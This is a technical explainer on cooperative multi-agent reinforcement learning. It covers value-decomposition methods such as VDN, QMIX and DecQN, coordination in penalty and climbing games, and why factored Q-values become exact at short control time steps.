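Suppose the first round of the climbing game ends at (+1, +1), worth 5. Subtracting 5 from every payoff and clipping negative results to 0 turns 11 into 6, 7 into 2, 6 into 1, and every other payoff into 0, including both −30s. Against a random partner, A's averages are now 2, 1 and 0, and B's are 2, 0.67 and 0.33, so both choose −1. Tao and colleagues report better results than the leading earlier methods in predator tasks and StarCraft II. Their method and optimistic ε-greedy exploration both train on the whole team's actions, which a learner working alone never sees.

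## What does centralised training add?

A learner working alone knows its own action and the team's reward. A training algorithm that also records the other agents' actions can estimate each agent's contribution. This removes much of the distortion caused by a partner's exploration and gives the team a better estimate of a situation's value. With the simplest methods, though, each agent still prefers the same action within a single step as it would after learning alone, so the traps in the penalty game remain.

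### Training together, acting apart

Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces *centralised training with decentralised execution*, the scheme that DecQN uses, to research on planning for teams with partial views. In that research, one planner computed every agent's policy, and each agent then carried out its own. The idea has older roots in the theory of team decisions that Marschak and Radner developed in the 1950s and 1960s. In reinforcement learning, a training phase, usually in a simulator or laboratory, replaced the planner.

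During centralised training, the algorithm may use anything that the agents will lack during execution, such as the simulator's full state, the other agents' policies, a joint value estimate, or network weights common to all agents. Amato notes that the term has "never been formally defined" and declines to define it, but counts any information or coordination that exists during learning and not during execution. This broad reading includes agents that learn separately but share weights. It also includes a central controller whose policy is split up afterwards, as in the argument that an optimal factored policy exists. Readers therefore learn little from the label unless they also know what the training pools and where the algorithm uses it.

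The most direct use of pooled information is to learn a Q-value for every joint action, which is impossible for a body with 38 motors. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) point out in *QMIX* that even where it is possible, it gives no obvious way to extract a separate policy for each agent. Value decomposition deals with both problems by building the joint Q-value from the agents' utilities.

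### Sums, mixtures and the condition behind them

The plainest decomposition is a sum. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced the version that most later work builds on, usually called VDN:

$$Q(o,a)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q_i(o_i,a_i)$$

Here *oᵢ* is what agent *i* has observed. The algorithm compares the sum with the team's reward and passes the error back through the sum into each agent's network, so nobody has to design a reward for each agent. As with DecQN's average, maximising each term separately also maximises the sum. The individual terms are utilities and can't be read as expected returns, because adding 5 to all of one agent's scores and subtracting 5 from all of another's leaves the sum and every agent's choice unchanged.

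Sunehag and colleagues wanted to avoid two failures. A fully central learner can end up with a "lazy" agent. If one football player already scores better than the other, the weaker one's shots lower the team's average, and it learns not to shoot. Independent learners may be rewarded for something a teammate they can't see did. In two-player mazes where each agent saw only a small window around itself, the decomposed learners did much better than both the central and the independent learners.

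Separate choice works whenever the agents' own best actions, put together, are the best joint action:

$$\arg\max_{a}Q(s,a)=\left(\arg\max_{a_1}Q_1(s,a_1),\;\dots,\;\arg\max_{a_n}Q_n(s,a_n)\right)$$

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this condition *individual-global-max*, or IGM. A sum always satisfies it, but so do many other combinations.

QMIX uses a wider family, in which the joint value can be any function of the utilities that never falls when a utility rises. If each agent picks the action with its highest utility, the team's joint action therefore still has the highest joint value. A *mixing network* with non-negative weights combines the utilities. A second set of small networks produces those weights from the full state, taking absolute values to keep them from going negative. The state can therefore change how the utilities combine in any way that keeps the weights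 non-negative. After training, the team discards the mixing network and each agent keeps its own utility network.

Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and the payoff is 0 if neither chooses B, 1 if one does, and 8 if both do. A sum of per-agent utilities cannot match these payoffs, because the first switch to B adds 1 and the second adds 7. A monotonic mixture can match them by cubing the sum of the agents' utilities, with a utility of 0 for A and 1 for B.

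QMIX fails where an agent's best action depends on what the others do simultaneously. In the penalty game, +1 is A's best reply to +1 and −1 is its best reply to −1, and no monotonic mixture can reproduce both preferences. IGM is a weaker requirement than monotonicity. Whenever a game has a single best joint action, IGM can be satisfied by giving each agent a utility of 1 for its part of that action and 0 for everything else. In the climbing game, both agents would have a utility of 1 for −1. Such utilities are hard to find without already knowing the best joint action.

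QTRAN learns an unrestricted joint value alongside the sum of the agents' utilities. After a correction, the sum must equal the joint value at the agents' greedy choice and may overestimate it anywhere else. In the climbing game, utilities of 5.5 for action −1 and 4 for the other two actions would meet this condition, because they sum to 11 at the best cell and to at least 8 everywhere else, where no payoff exceeds 7. In a three-action game of their own, Son and colleagues found that QTRAN's agents chose the best joint action while VDN's agents chose two other actions.

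A later method, QPLEX, can represent every joint value that satisfies IGM, but it may not find the best one. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) proved in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* that an idealised learner with this full class of functions reaches the global optimum if it minimises its error exactly in every round. Tao and colleagues found that QPLEX has several suboptimal stable points under gradient training.

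### DecQN as an algorithm

Seyde and colleagues applied the sum to the motors of one robot. A single network takes the robot's whole state as input, and all motors share its layers up to the last. The output layer gives one utility for each *bin* of each motor, a bin being one of the discrete thrust levels. With *M* motors, the joint Q-value is the average of the utilities of the chosen bins:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}Q^{j}(s_t,a_t^{j})$$

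The best joint action then splits into separate maxima:

$$\arg\max_{a_t}Q(s_t,a_t)=\left(\arg\max_{a_t^1}Q^1(s_t,a_t^1),\;\dots,\;\arg\max_{a_t^M}Q^M(s_t,a_t^M)\right)$$

The same shortcut gives the learning target, which needs the value of the best joint action in the next state:

$$y_t=r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max_{a_{t+1}^{j}}Q^{j}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}^{j})$$

Suppose the bins chosen for the two thrusters have utilities of 91 and 90, so the joint estimate is their average, 90.5. The reward is 0, and the best utilities in the next state are 92 and 90, which average 91. With γ at 0.99, the target is 90.09. The joint estimate is 0.41 too high, and training uses that one error to lower both chosen utilities. A single step can't show which thruster was at fault, but over many steps with different combinations of actions, the utility of an action that tends to accompany lower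 targets falls more.

The working algorithm also uses standard techniques. It sums rewards over three steps before using an estimate of later rewards, takes next-state values from a slowly updated copy of the network, and draws batches of 256 from a memory of up to a million past steps, favouring steps with large errors.

Dividing by *M* doesn't change which joint values the sum can represent, but it affects learning. Seyde and colleagues found that the average scaled better than the sum to bodies with many motors. One plausible reason is that errors add up in a sum. If the maximum over noisy scores overstates each motor's utility by 0.1 early in training, the dog's target rises by 0.1 with an average and by 3.8 with a sum.

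### The two-step game

Rashid and colleagues designed a small game to show what a sum can't represent. In the first step, agent 1 picks which of two payoff matrices the agents will play in the second. The safe matrix pays 7 whatever they do. The risky one is the game that pays 0, 1, 1 and 8. The best plan is for agent 1 to pick the risky matrix and then for both agents to play B, which pays 8.

In the risky matrix, B is the better action for each agent whatever the other does. The agents can go wrong in the first step, where agent 1 has to know the value of the risky matrix.

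Wang and colleagues derived what the best-fitting sum looks like when agents explore independently of one another. With *y* for the target, it comes to:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[\,y\mid a_i\,]-(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\,y\,]$$

Each agent contributes the average result of its own action, and the formula subtracts the overall average so that it isn't counted *n* times. If both agents pick at random, B averages 4.5 for each of them and the whole matrix averages 2.5. The fit at (B, B) is therefore 4.5 + 4.5 − 2.5 = 6.5. This is below 7, so agent 1 picks the safe matrix and the team scores one point less than it could have.

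If the agents explore around B with ε = 0.5, each plays B three times in four. The average payoff is then 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 8 = 6.25 for B and 4.875 for the whole matrix. The fitted value at (B, B) becomes 6.25 + 6.25 − 4.875 = 7.625, and agent 1 picks the risky matrix.

| Joint action | True payoff | Best sum, random data | VDN as trained | QMIX as trained | Best sum, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
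| (A, A) | 0 | −1.5 | −1.87 | 0.00 | −3.375 |
| (A, B) | 1 | 2.5 | 2.31 | 1.00 | 2.125 |
| (B, A) | 1 | 2.5 | 2.33 | 1.00 | 2.125 |
| (B, B) | 8 | 6.5 | 6.51 | 8.00 | 7.625 |

The trained values come from Rashid and colleagues, who ran 5,000 episodes of purely random play so that only the limits of each representation would matter. VDN's estimate of the best cell is within 0.01 of the formula, and VDN earned 7 while QMIX earned 8. Seyde and colleagues repeated the game with DecQN, which failed with random play but solved the game at ε = 0.5, where its estimates were accurate around the best policy. DecQN succeeded at that setting because, as the last column shows, the fit at (B, B) improves while the fit at (A, A), which the agents now rarely visit, gets worse.

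If each agent plays B with probability *p*, the sum underestimates the best cell by 6(1 − *p*)², where 6 is how much more the pair gains by switching to B together than the two switches bring separately. The estimate exceeds 7 for any ε below about 0.82. An agent learning alone does worse because its partner's exploration lowers its score for B to 1 + 7*p*, so it values the risky matrix above 7 only if ε is below about 0.29. At ε = 0.5 its score is 6.25, so it plays safe, while agents trained with the sum take the risk.

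This is the clearest gain from joint training, but it has limits. If the safe matrix's payoff were 7.9, the sum would also need ε below about 0.26. The formula assumes that the agents explore independently, but a replay memory mixes data from several past policies, which makes the recorded actions correlated. This does little harm here, since a memory filled half with random play and half with play at ε = 0.5 gives 7.18. Wang and colleagues show that, in general, a learner using a sum can diverge, and that data from the current policy guarantee convergence only near the optimum.

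The formula also implies that, in a one-step game, an agent trained jointly with a sum ranks its actions as an independent learner would, because its utility is its plain average minus a constant. Agents that have settled on the middle action therefore still stay there when ε is 0.5 and the penalty is between −38 and −2.

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the longer account of QMIX, reports the final rewards of four more variants, which help isolate what made the difference. Independent learners earned 7, as did a sum with state-dependent weights and a plain sum with an added state term. A non-linear mixture earned 8 even though its weights did not depend on the state. For a fixed state, a weighted sum is still linear in the agents' values, so making the weights depend on the state can't help in this game.

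Another remedy is to weight the data deliberately. Weighted QMIX counts errors fully for the joint action currently ranked best and for any that appear better, and discounts the rest. Amato notes that a weighting that recovers the optimal policy always exists. But Weighted QMIX's rule doesn't always find it, and Tao and colleagues construct a game in which the optimum is unstable no matter how strongly the rule discounts the other actions.

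### When every motor learns for itself

All of a robot's motors can have the same input and still learn separately. Tavakoli, Pardo and Kormushev (2017), in *Action Branching Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built such a learner, the Branching Dueling Q-Network (BDQ). Its motors share the network's early layers, and each then has a branch of its own. They also share a target, the reward plus the discounted average of the branches' best next scores. The loss, however, compares every branch's score with that target separately:

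$$L=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(y-Q^{j}(s,a^{j})\right)^2$$

In the thruster example, the target of 90.09 makes the x-thruster's 91 too high and the y-thruster's 90 slightly too low, so training pushes them in opposite directions. DecQN requires only that their average be right. The relation between the two losses is exact when both use squared errors and the same target:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}(y-Q^{j})^2=(y-\bar{Q})^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}(Q^{j}-\bar{Q})^2$$

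The first term on the right is DecQN's loss. The second penalises any spread among the motors' scores, so BDQ's loss pulls each score towards the value of the whole joint action, as independent learning does. In the two-step game at ε = 0.5, both of BDQ's scores for B would converge to 6.25, and BDQ would choose the safe matrix.

Seyde and colleagues compared DecQN with a version that lacked only the averaging, so that each motor learned against the target on its own. DecQN reached better final performance and learned more stably, especially on bodies with many motors, and the gap widened when they raised the number of bins from 3 to 21. They saw a similar trend with the original BDQ after retuning its settings, but BDQ differs from DecQN in several other ways, so the first comparison is more informative.

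A rough calculation suggests why the number of motors matters. Suppose a team of 38 motors loses one point each time a motor makes a non-greedy choice, and ε is 0.1 with three bins. A motor learning alone has to detect its own one-point effect while the other 37 lower the team's score by about 2.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. A joint fit attributes each loss to the motor that caused it, which leaves no error in this purely additive case. With 21 bins, neighbouring thrust levels differ less in value, so the same noise would hide the differences more easily.

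Tavakoli and colleagues had considered averaging the errors before squaring them, which is the same as DecQN's joint loss when the target is shared, but objected that errors of opposite sign cancel. In their tests the separate loss was mildly better, and BDQ was not very sensitive to the choice. The cancellation is harmless for a value decomposition, because only the total has to be right. The two findings may differ because the later work tested larger bodies, with up to 38 motors rather than 17. The agents also differed in their branches and exploration, so the disagreement isn't fully settled.

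### Joint training and shared input

Tavakoli and colleagues also trained a fully independent version, with a separate network for every motor and no shared parameters. All the networks still received the whole state.

| Robot learner | Input to each motor's score | Parameters the motors share | What must match the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent networks | whole state | none | each score |
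| BDQ | whole state | early layers | each score |
| DecQN | whole state | all but the output layer | the average score |

The independent networks got rapidly worse as the number of motors grew, while BDQ kept learning. Tavakoli and colleagues credit the shared layers, which learn from every motor's errors at once. These layers probably explain much of the difference, but BDQ's branches also share one estimate of the state's value, while each independent network had its own. The input is the same in every row of the table, so these differences in performance come from training. Seeing the same state makes a good factored policy possible but doesn't ensure that separate learners will find one.

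All of these comparisons keep the shared state, so they don't measure what it contributes. QMIX's tests on StarCraft II come closer, because each agent sees only what is within its range and the full state enters only through the mixing network. On a map with two types of unit, Rashid and colleagues needed both the state and non-linear mixing to do well. Without the state, non-linear mixing did about as well as a sum or slightly better. In DecQN, every utility already depends on the full state. Seyde and colleagues tried a learned combination inspired by QMIX and concluded that access to the full state outweighed the possible gains from more complex mixing. In principle, mixing weights that depend only on the state could add nothing, because utilities that depend on the state can absorb them.

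The StarCraft agents have to act separately because the game hides information from them, but a single robot has no such constraint. One computer runs one network and sends a command to every motor. Execution is decentralised only in that the computer takes 38 small maxima instead of one enormous one. This saves computation, and a designer can give up some of the saving to let some motors choose jointly. Tavakoli, Fatemi and Kormushev's *Learning to Represent Action Values as a Hypergraph on the Action Vertices* (2020) allows utilities for groups of motors as well as for single ones. If the dog's 38 motors, with three thrust levels each, formed 19 separate pairs, the network would need 171 outputs instead of 114, and the controller could still maximise over each pair separately. The network could then represent any dependence within a pair, such as the one in the penalty game. Overlapping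 pairs would represent more, but one motor's best action would then depend on its neighbours' actions, so the controller would have to search for the best combination. Larger groups also learn more slowly, because under random play each combination of two motors' thrusts comes up on one step in nine, compared with one in three for a single motor's thrust.

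## How can velocity act as a signal between agents?

Letting some motors choose actions as a pair is one way to handle the penalty game. Seyde and colleagues found that DecQN could also coordinate in that game with separate utilities, once the agents' actions moved something both observed.

### The same game with and without motion

In an experiment by Seyde and colleagues, one agent sets the acceleration of a point mass along the x-axis and the other sets it along the y-axis, each choosing −1, 0 or +1. The reward still comes from the payoff table of the penalty game, so it depends on whether the two accelerations match, not on where the mass goes. They trained DecQN for 200,000 steps with ε at 0.5.

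In one version, the game resets after every step, so the mass never builds up speed. In the other, it resets after 1,000 steps, so the accelerations add up. When the penalty was high, DecQN solved the 1,000-step version but did not reliably solve the one-step version.

The researchers then gave the trained network a range of velocities and looked at the actions it chose. When the velocities on the two axes clearly pointed the same way, the chosen accelerations pointed that way too. They concluded that shared observations matter for coordination and called the effect "implicit communication".

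Other factored networks share DecQN's one-step failure. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tests several on a one-step penalty game for larger teams. None reproduced the whole payoff structure, and their errors were at the two best joint actions.

### A record the team writes itself

Without friction, and with a time step of one, the mass's velocity is its starting velocity plus every acceleration since:

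$$v_t = v_0 + \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} a_\tau$$

After three rounds of (+1, +1) from rest, the velocity is (+3, +3). An agent that observes this velocity can tell which way its partner has been pushing, even though its policy has no memory and the agents never exchange messages. The agents get no reward for velocity in this game, so it is useful only as a public signal. It works like the lamp in the corridor, except that the agents' own actions set it.

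Game theorists usually give players a record of past play directly. In the repeated games of *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (2021), players remember every past choice of every player and keep trying until they first coordinate. Velocity is a much cruder record. Starting from rest, ten rounds of the penalty game can go in about 3.5 billion ways but lead to only 441 different velocities. If the team plays (+1, +1) and then (−1, −1), it coordinates twice but ends at rest, so neither success can be detected from its velocity.

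Even a crude record like velocity lets agents coordinate on a random direction, which they can't do through separate choices within a single step. Suppose the mass is at rest, and the x-agent tosses a coin and pushes +1 or −1 while the y-agent plays 0. The reward for this step is 0, but afterwards the velocity is (+1, 0) or (−1, 0), and both agents can follow it. The team then receives a reward of 10 on every later step. With γ at 0.99, the discounted return is 990, compared with 1,000 for a team that had agreed on a direction beforehand. The velocity itself doesn't affect the reward, but the push that changes it does, so signalling here loses one step's reward.

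### Two rules for reading the velocity

Whether the agents can use the record depends on how they read it. Under an *own-velocity rule*, each agent pushes in the direction the mass is moving along that agent's axis, and plays 0 if the mass isn't moving on that axis. Under a *sum rule*, both agents add the two velocities and push in the direction given by the sign of the sum, choosing +1 if the sum is zero.

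| Starting velocity | Rule | First joint action | Next velocity | Reward on every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, −1) | own velocity | (+1, −1) | (+2, −2) | *k* |
| (+1, −1) | sum | (+1, +1) | (+2, 0) | 10 |
| (+1, 0) | own velocity | (+1, 0) | (+2, 0) | 0 |
| (+1, 0) | sum | (+1, +1) | (+2, +1) | 10 |

From (+1, −1), the own-velocity rule makes the disagreement permanent, because each push increases the velocity that caused it. With *k* at −30, the discounted total is −3,000. Random exploration doesn't help much. At ε = 0.5, an agent with a velocity of +1 on its axis pushes +1 on two steps in three and −1 on one in six, and its velocity has a one in four chance of ever returning to zero. Under the sum rule, the agents agree from the first step, and each joint push moves the sum further from zero. If one agent's random push changes the sum, both agents see the same new value.

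The sum rule needs the fixed tie-break for the same reason the corridor robots needed a convention. Unlike the own-velocity rule, it also requires each agent to see the other's axis.

The two rules give the same actions whenever the two velocities have the same sign. Seyde and colleagues found a clear correspondence in those cases, so their plot rules out agents that always push +1 but can't show which of the two rules the agents had learned. The success in the long game is better evidence. If exploratory pushes set a mass moving from rest, its two velocities will have opposite signs about half the time, and agents using only their own velocities would usually stay mismatched. DecQN's agents therefore probably use more than their own velocities, at least in the states they meet often.

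### Why a signal helps when a constant rule would do

Neither rule is necessary, because two agents that always play +1 earn 10 on every step without observing anything. Agents can also succeed without observations in some other cooperative tasks. In CoopPush, a test in which particles push boulders onto landmarks, Flavin and Sen shuffle the particles' starting positions at every reset so that agents can't memorise a policy that ignores the state. The penalty game has no such safeguard, so a high score alone doesn't show that the agents use velocity.

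If velocity matters here, it must be because it helps the agents find a good joint action during training. The best-fitting sum that Wang and colleagues derived scores an agent's action in a given state by its average result across the partner's actions, using only data from that state. Velocity changes which data go into each average.

In the one-step game, every play goes into a single pool. DecQN's memory can hold all 200,000 steps of this experiment, so it never discards the earliest plays, although the algorithm doesn't sample them all equally often. Suppose half the plays come from a period when both agents favoured +1 and half from a period when both favoured −1, with ε at 0.5 and *k* at −30. Each extreme action then averages −2.33, because the pool includes pushes of +1 made while the partner favoured −1, and the reverse. The middle action averages 0.33, so both agents switch to it,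 even though the plays from either period alone would have led them to keep the action they favoured then. A sum fitted to this pool also ranks the middle action first.

In the long game, the first habit drives the mass towards velocities like (+50, +50) and the second towards (−50, −50), so the two sets of plays mostly end up in different states. Among the plays at positive velocities, +1 averages 1.67, the middle action 0.33 and −1 about −18. Each agent therefore has good reason to keep pushing +1, which keeps the velocity positive and produces more data of the same kind. The same happens with −1 at negative velocities. The agents no longer have to choose between two equally good habits, because each habit has its own region of the state space.

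This account does not explain how coordination begins. Early in training, agents act at random, so their actions are unrelated to velocity, and at *k* = −30 the middle action does best on average in every state. Agents must therefore happen to start with a useful habit in some region, perhaps because the untrained network's scores favour +1 there. The one-step game has one chance per run for this to happen, while the long game has many, because an agent's initial preferences can differ between velocities. That would fit the one-step game failing in only some runs, but Seyde and colleagues did not test it.

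DecQN solved the two-step game at ε = 0.5 but not with purely random play. Plots of the replay memory at three stages of early training show that, at ε = 0.5, the agents' own policy shaped which action pairs were common. This supports the general idea that agents can concentrate their data on one pattern of behavior, although the game did not involve velocity.

A result from robot tasks gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker, 2026) presents a successor to DecQN that adds and removes thrust levels during training. Replacing ε-greedy exploration with a softmax whose temperature fell over time reduced returns on four simulated robot tasks by 23 to 100 percent. In the main runs, the scores of a motor's nine thrust levels typically differed by only 0.5 to 2.9 percent of their average. A softmax over such similar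 scores is close to a random choice unless the temperature is very low, so the actions in the data may never have settled into a consistent pattern. The temperature schedule was not tuned, and a better one might have done well.

### Other explanations for the long game's success

The long game differs from the one-step game in more than the velocity signal.

More practice is the simplest alternative explanation, but the agents had the same amount in one-step and long games. Seyde and colleagues list a single training budget of 200,000 steps for the penalty game, enough for 200,000 one-step games or 200 long ones, and each step is one play of the payoff table.

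Bootstrapping, the use of the next state's estimated value in the learning target, is a more serious rival. Suppose the team already plays (+1, +1) wherever both velocities are positive, which is worth 1,000, and plays (0, 0) everywhere else, which is worth 200. The mass is at rest and ε is 0.5, so the y-agent plays 0 on two steps in three. The x-agent's averages are

$$\text{score}(+1)=\tfrac{2}{3}(198)+\tfrac{1}{6}(10+990)+\tfrac{1}{6}(k+198)\approx 331.7+\tfrac{k}{6}$$

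$$\text{score}(0)=\tfrac{2}{3}(2+198)+\tfrac{1}{3}(198)\approx 199.3$$

The x-agent therefore prefers +1 unless the penalty is below about −794, whereas in the one-step game a pair that has settled on the middle stays there for any penalty below −2. Bootstrapping can thus spread a good habit from one region of the state space to the next, because the prospect of earning 10 a step for a long time outweighs the risk of one penalty. This may well account for much of the long game's success. The agents still need to see the velocity to distinguish the good region from the rest, but the effect comes more from some states becoming more valuable than from velocity serving as a record of the partner's habits.

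Variation in the network's input could also be enough, regardless of what it means. If both agents saw the same arbitrary number at each step, they could in principle learn a different joint behavior for each value, as the robots did with the lamp.

### The missing control experiment

Hiding the velocity and training again would directly test the signal explanation. Seyde and colleagues report no such run for the penalty game or for any robot. They removed or replaced only parts of the learning algorithm, one at a time, such as prioritised replay, double Q-learning, multi-step returns and the averaging of utilities.

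In the closest test, Seyde and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the observations on several robot tasks. DecQN did about as well as D4PG, an established method with continuous actions, on most of them but clearly worse on Humanoid Walk, and they suggest that noise made coordination harder. However, DecQN has one network and one input, so the noise made the observation less accurate but all the motors still shared it.

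Later work on the method has focused on the actions. Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2024) varied the number of thrust levels in *Growing Q-Networks* and subtracted a penalty for large thrusts from the reward. Nooranbakht and colleagues ran their ablations on the growth and pruning of thrust levels, the initial number of levels and the exploration rule. In both papers' comparisons with DecQN, the motors observed the full state.

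A run that hides velocity would have to hide position too, because position accumulates velocity and so also records past pushes. Replacing all four numbers with a constant would make the long game almost the same learning problem as the one-step game. The learning target would be the reward plus 0.99 times the value of the best joint action in a state that always looks the same, so bootstrapping would add the same constant to every target and leave the ranking of actions unchanged. If observing the state helps, DecQN should become unreliable again at high penalties. If it still solved the game, neither velocity nor bootstrapping between distinguishable states could be the reason for its success.

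That run alone would not separate the remaining explanations, but some small variations on it would.

| Change to the long game | What the change removes | Result that would favour velocity as a record |
|---|---|---|
| Constant input | every difference between states | DecQN fails at high penalties |
| Shared random numbers, redrawn each step | the record of past pushes | DecQN fails although its input varies |
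| Velocity visible, discount set to 0 | bootstrapping | DecQN still succeeds |
| Each agent sees only its own axis | the view of the partner's pushes | agents often stay mismatched |

The last change needs a separate network for each agent, because DecQN's shared layers would otherwise mix information from the two axes. It therefore alters training as well as observation. A fairer version would add a comparison run in which both networks receive the full state.

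The first three changes would take little compute, since the original runs took 200,000 steps, compared with five million for the simulated dog. Seyde's released code is a minimal version of DecQN whose example trains a walking robot, so anyone repeating the penalty game would probably have to rebuild the game first, including the penalty values and the starting state of the mass. The starting state matters because a mass that starts each one-step game with a random velocity would give the agents a public signal even in the version without motion.

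## Does coordination happen between actions or between states?

Seyde and colleagues never hid the velocity from DecQN, but in another experiment they changed what was rewarded and kept the agents' observations the same.

### The climbing game with two kinds of reward

The experiment used the climbing game, in which the joint actions next to the best one carry heavy penalties and a safer joint action gives a lower reward. The point mass, the exploration rate and the training budget were the same as in the penalty game.

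In the first version, the reward depends on the two thrusts, and DecQN often settled on the safer cell unless it used optimistic updates. Seyde and colleagues added optimism to the version in which the mass keeps moving for 1,000 steps, so observing the velocity was evidently not enough by itself. Agents can infer from the velocity which of two equally good joint actions the team has been choosing, as in the penalty game, but a stray thrust that lands next to the best cell still lowers the reward as much as before.

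In the second version, the reward depends on the state the mass reaches. Here DecQN did about as well as an ordinary DQN, which can represent any payoff table. Optimism now hindered learning.

Rewarding states instead of actions matters because one thrust moves the mass only a little. Suppose the team gets the best payoff in every state where both coordinates are below −5, and the mass is at (−8, −8). If the x-agent pushes the wrong way for one step, the mass stays in the region and the team still gets the full payoff. When the reward depends on the thrusts, the same mistake immediately gives a reward of −30.

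Seyde and colleagues link the harm from optimism to the need to explore the state space. A plausible mechanism is that an optimistic learner treats a high guess like a high reward. If the network values an unvisited state at 8 when its true value is 5, ordinary updates lower the estimate after a few visits. A strictly optimistic rule keeps the 8, and neighbouring states inherit 0.99 × 8 through their learning targets. When the reward depends only on thrusts, every state offers the same payoffs, so such errors probably matter less.

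From these results and the robot benchmarks, Seyde and colleagues concluded that their tasks need coordination "in higher-level integrated spaces", such as velocity and position. Their evidence is one small game and an interpretation of benchmark scores. They did not measure how much one motor's best action in a walking robot depends on another motor's action. The game shows only that DecQN and DQN did equally well, which would also be true if both had stopped at the same inferior state. There is a stronger, mathematical argument for the conclusion, which depends on how long each action lasts.

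### What one thrust does to the value of the next state

Let *f*(*s*) be the state that one time step would produce if nobody acted, and let *gᵢ*(*s*) be the direction and strength with which agent *i*'s action changes the state per second. If the step lasts Δ*t* seconds, the next state is

$$s' = f(s) + \Delta t\sum_{i} g_i(s)\,a_i$$

Engineers call such dynamics *control-affine* because each action enters only as a multiplier. The thrusters fit this form, since a thrust of +1 for 0.1 seconds adds 0.1 to the velocity on its axis regardless of what the other thruster does.

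If the reward depends on the state and not on the thrusts, joint actions differ in value only through V(*s′*), the value of the state they lead to. When V is smooth, a Taylor expansion around *f*(*s*) gives

$$V(s') \approx V(f) + \Delta t\sum_i h_i\,a_i + \frac{\Delta t^2}{2}\sum_i\sum_j H_{ij}\,a_i a_j$$

Here *hᵢ* is the slope of V in the direction that agent *i* pushes, and *Hᵢⱼ* measures how much agent *j*'s push changes that slope. The middle term is a sum with one entry per agent. Products of two agents' actions appear only in the last term, which is multiplied by Δ*t*². Halving the time step therefore halves each agent's own effect but quarters the interactions.

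The slopes depend only on the state, so agents that see the whole state can in principle all work out the same list of slopes. Each agent then needs only its own slope and doesn't have to know what the others will do, because to first order their choices don't change which of its actions is best.

### A worked example

Suppose the value of a state is V = −(*vₓ* − *v*ᵧ)², so the team wants the two velocities to match. Write *d* for the difference *vₓ* − *v*ᵧ. For this V the expansion is exact:

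$$V(s') = -d^2 - 2d\,\Delta t\,a_x + 2d\,\Delta t\,a_y - \Delta t^2\,(a_x^2 + a_y^2) + 2\,\Delta t^2\,a_x a_y$$

Let *d* be −1, so the mass moves too slowly along x. With Δ*t* at 0.1, a thrust of +1 by the x-agent adds 0.2 through the slope, and a thrust of −1 by the y-agent adds another 0.2. Each agent's squared term subtracts 0.01, and the interaction term has a magnitude of 0.02, so pushing +1 is best for the x-agent whatever the y-agent does.

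With Δ*t* = 1, the own effect and the interaction are both 2. If both agents push at full force, *d* jumps from −1 to +1 and the value stays at −1. The best joint actions are (+1, 0) and (0, −1), which both bring *d* to 0. Combining one agent's action from the first pair with the other agent's action from the second leaves *d* at +1 or −1, so, as in the corridor, each agent has to know which of them will move.

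For a general *d*, full force is each agent's best choice regardless of its partner whenever |*d*| is greater than 1.5 Δ*t*.

| Time step | Own effect at *d* = −1 | Interaction | Partner's choice can matter when \|*d*\| is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.015 |

At *d* = 0 both slopes are zero at every time step, leaving only −Δ*t*²(*aₓ* − *a*ᵧ)², a small matching game. Coordination between actions therefore matters again at the state the team was trying to reach. It is easy with three thrust levels, because 0 is the safest choice against an unpredictable partner and (0, 0) is optimal. Agents with only +1 and −1 need a convention, and without one they mismatch half the time. A mismatch lowers this term by 0.04 when Δ*t* is 0.1 and by 4 when it is 1.

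At short time steps, the coupling between the agents moves into the state. If the y-agent pushes +1 for ten steps of 0.1 seconds while the x-agent rests, *d* falls from −1 to −2, and the value of the x-agent's next push doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. That increase of 0.2 is the sum of ten interactions of 0.02, one per step. The x-agent can respond to each interaction one step after it happens, provided that it sees its partner's velocity. Its slope is −2(*vₓ* − *v*ᵧ), so an agent that saw only its own axis could not work out which way to push.

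### How much a sum can lose

Suppose the true Q-value is a sum of separate scores plus an interaction of magnitude at most *c*. Choosing by the sum can overrate the chosen joint action by *c* and underrate the best one by *c*, so each choice loses at most 2*c*. In the example with Δ*t* = 0.1, this bound is 0.04, which equals the loss from a mismatch at *d* = 0. The loss per step shrinks with Δ*t* squared while the number of steps per second grows as 1/Δ*t*, so the total loss over a fixed time shrinks in proportion to Δ*t*.

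Nooranbakht and colleagues write that DecQN's decomposition is exact when the action dimensions are independent and approximate otherwise. According to the expansion, the quality of the approximation depends on the control frequency, even for the same robot and task.

In the limit of very short steps, the sum becomes exact for control-affine dynamics. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, treat the reward as accruing at a rate *r* per second and set the discount for one step to γ to the power Δ*t*, so that the agent looks equally many seconds ahead at every control frequency. They prove that the gap between Q and V, divided by Δ*t*, has a well-defined limit. Keeping the first-order terms of their expansion gives

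$$\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\Delta t}\;\to\; r(s,a) + \nabla V(s)\cdot F(s,a) + \ln\gamma\; V(s)$$

where *F* is the rate at which the state changes. The action appears only in *r* and *F*. If each is a sum of separate contributions from the agents, so is the whole expression, however curved V may be.

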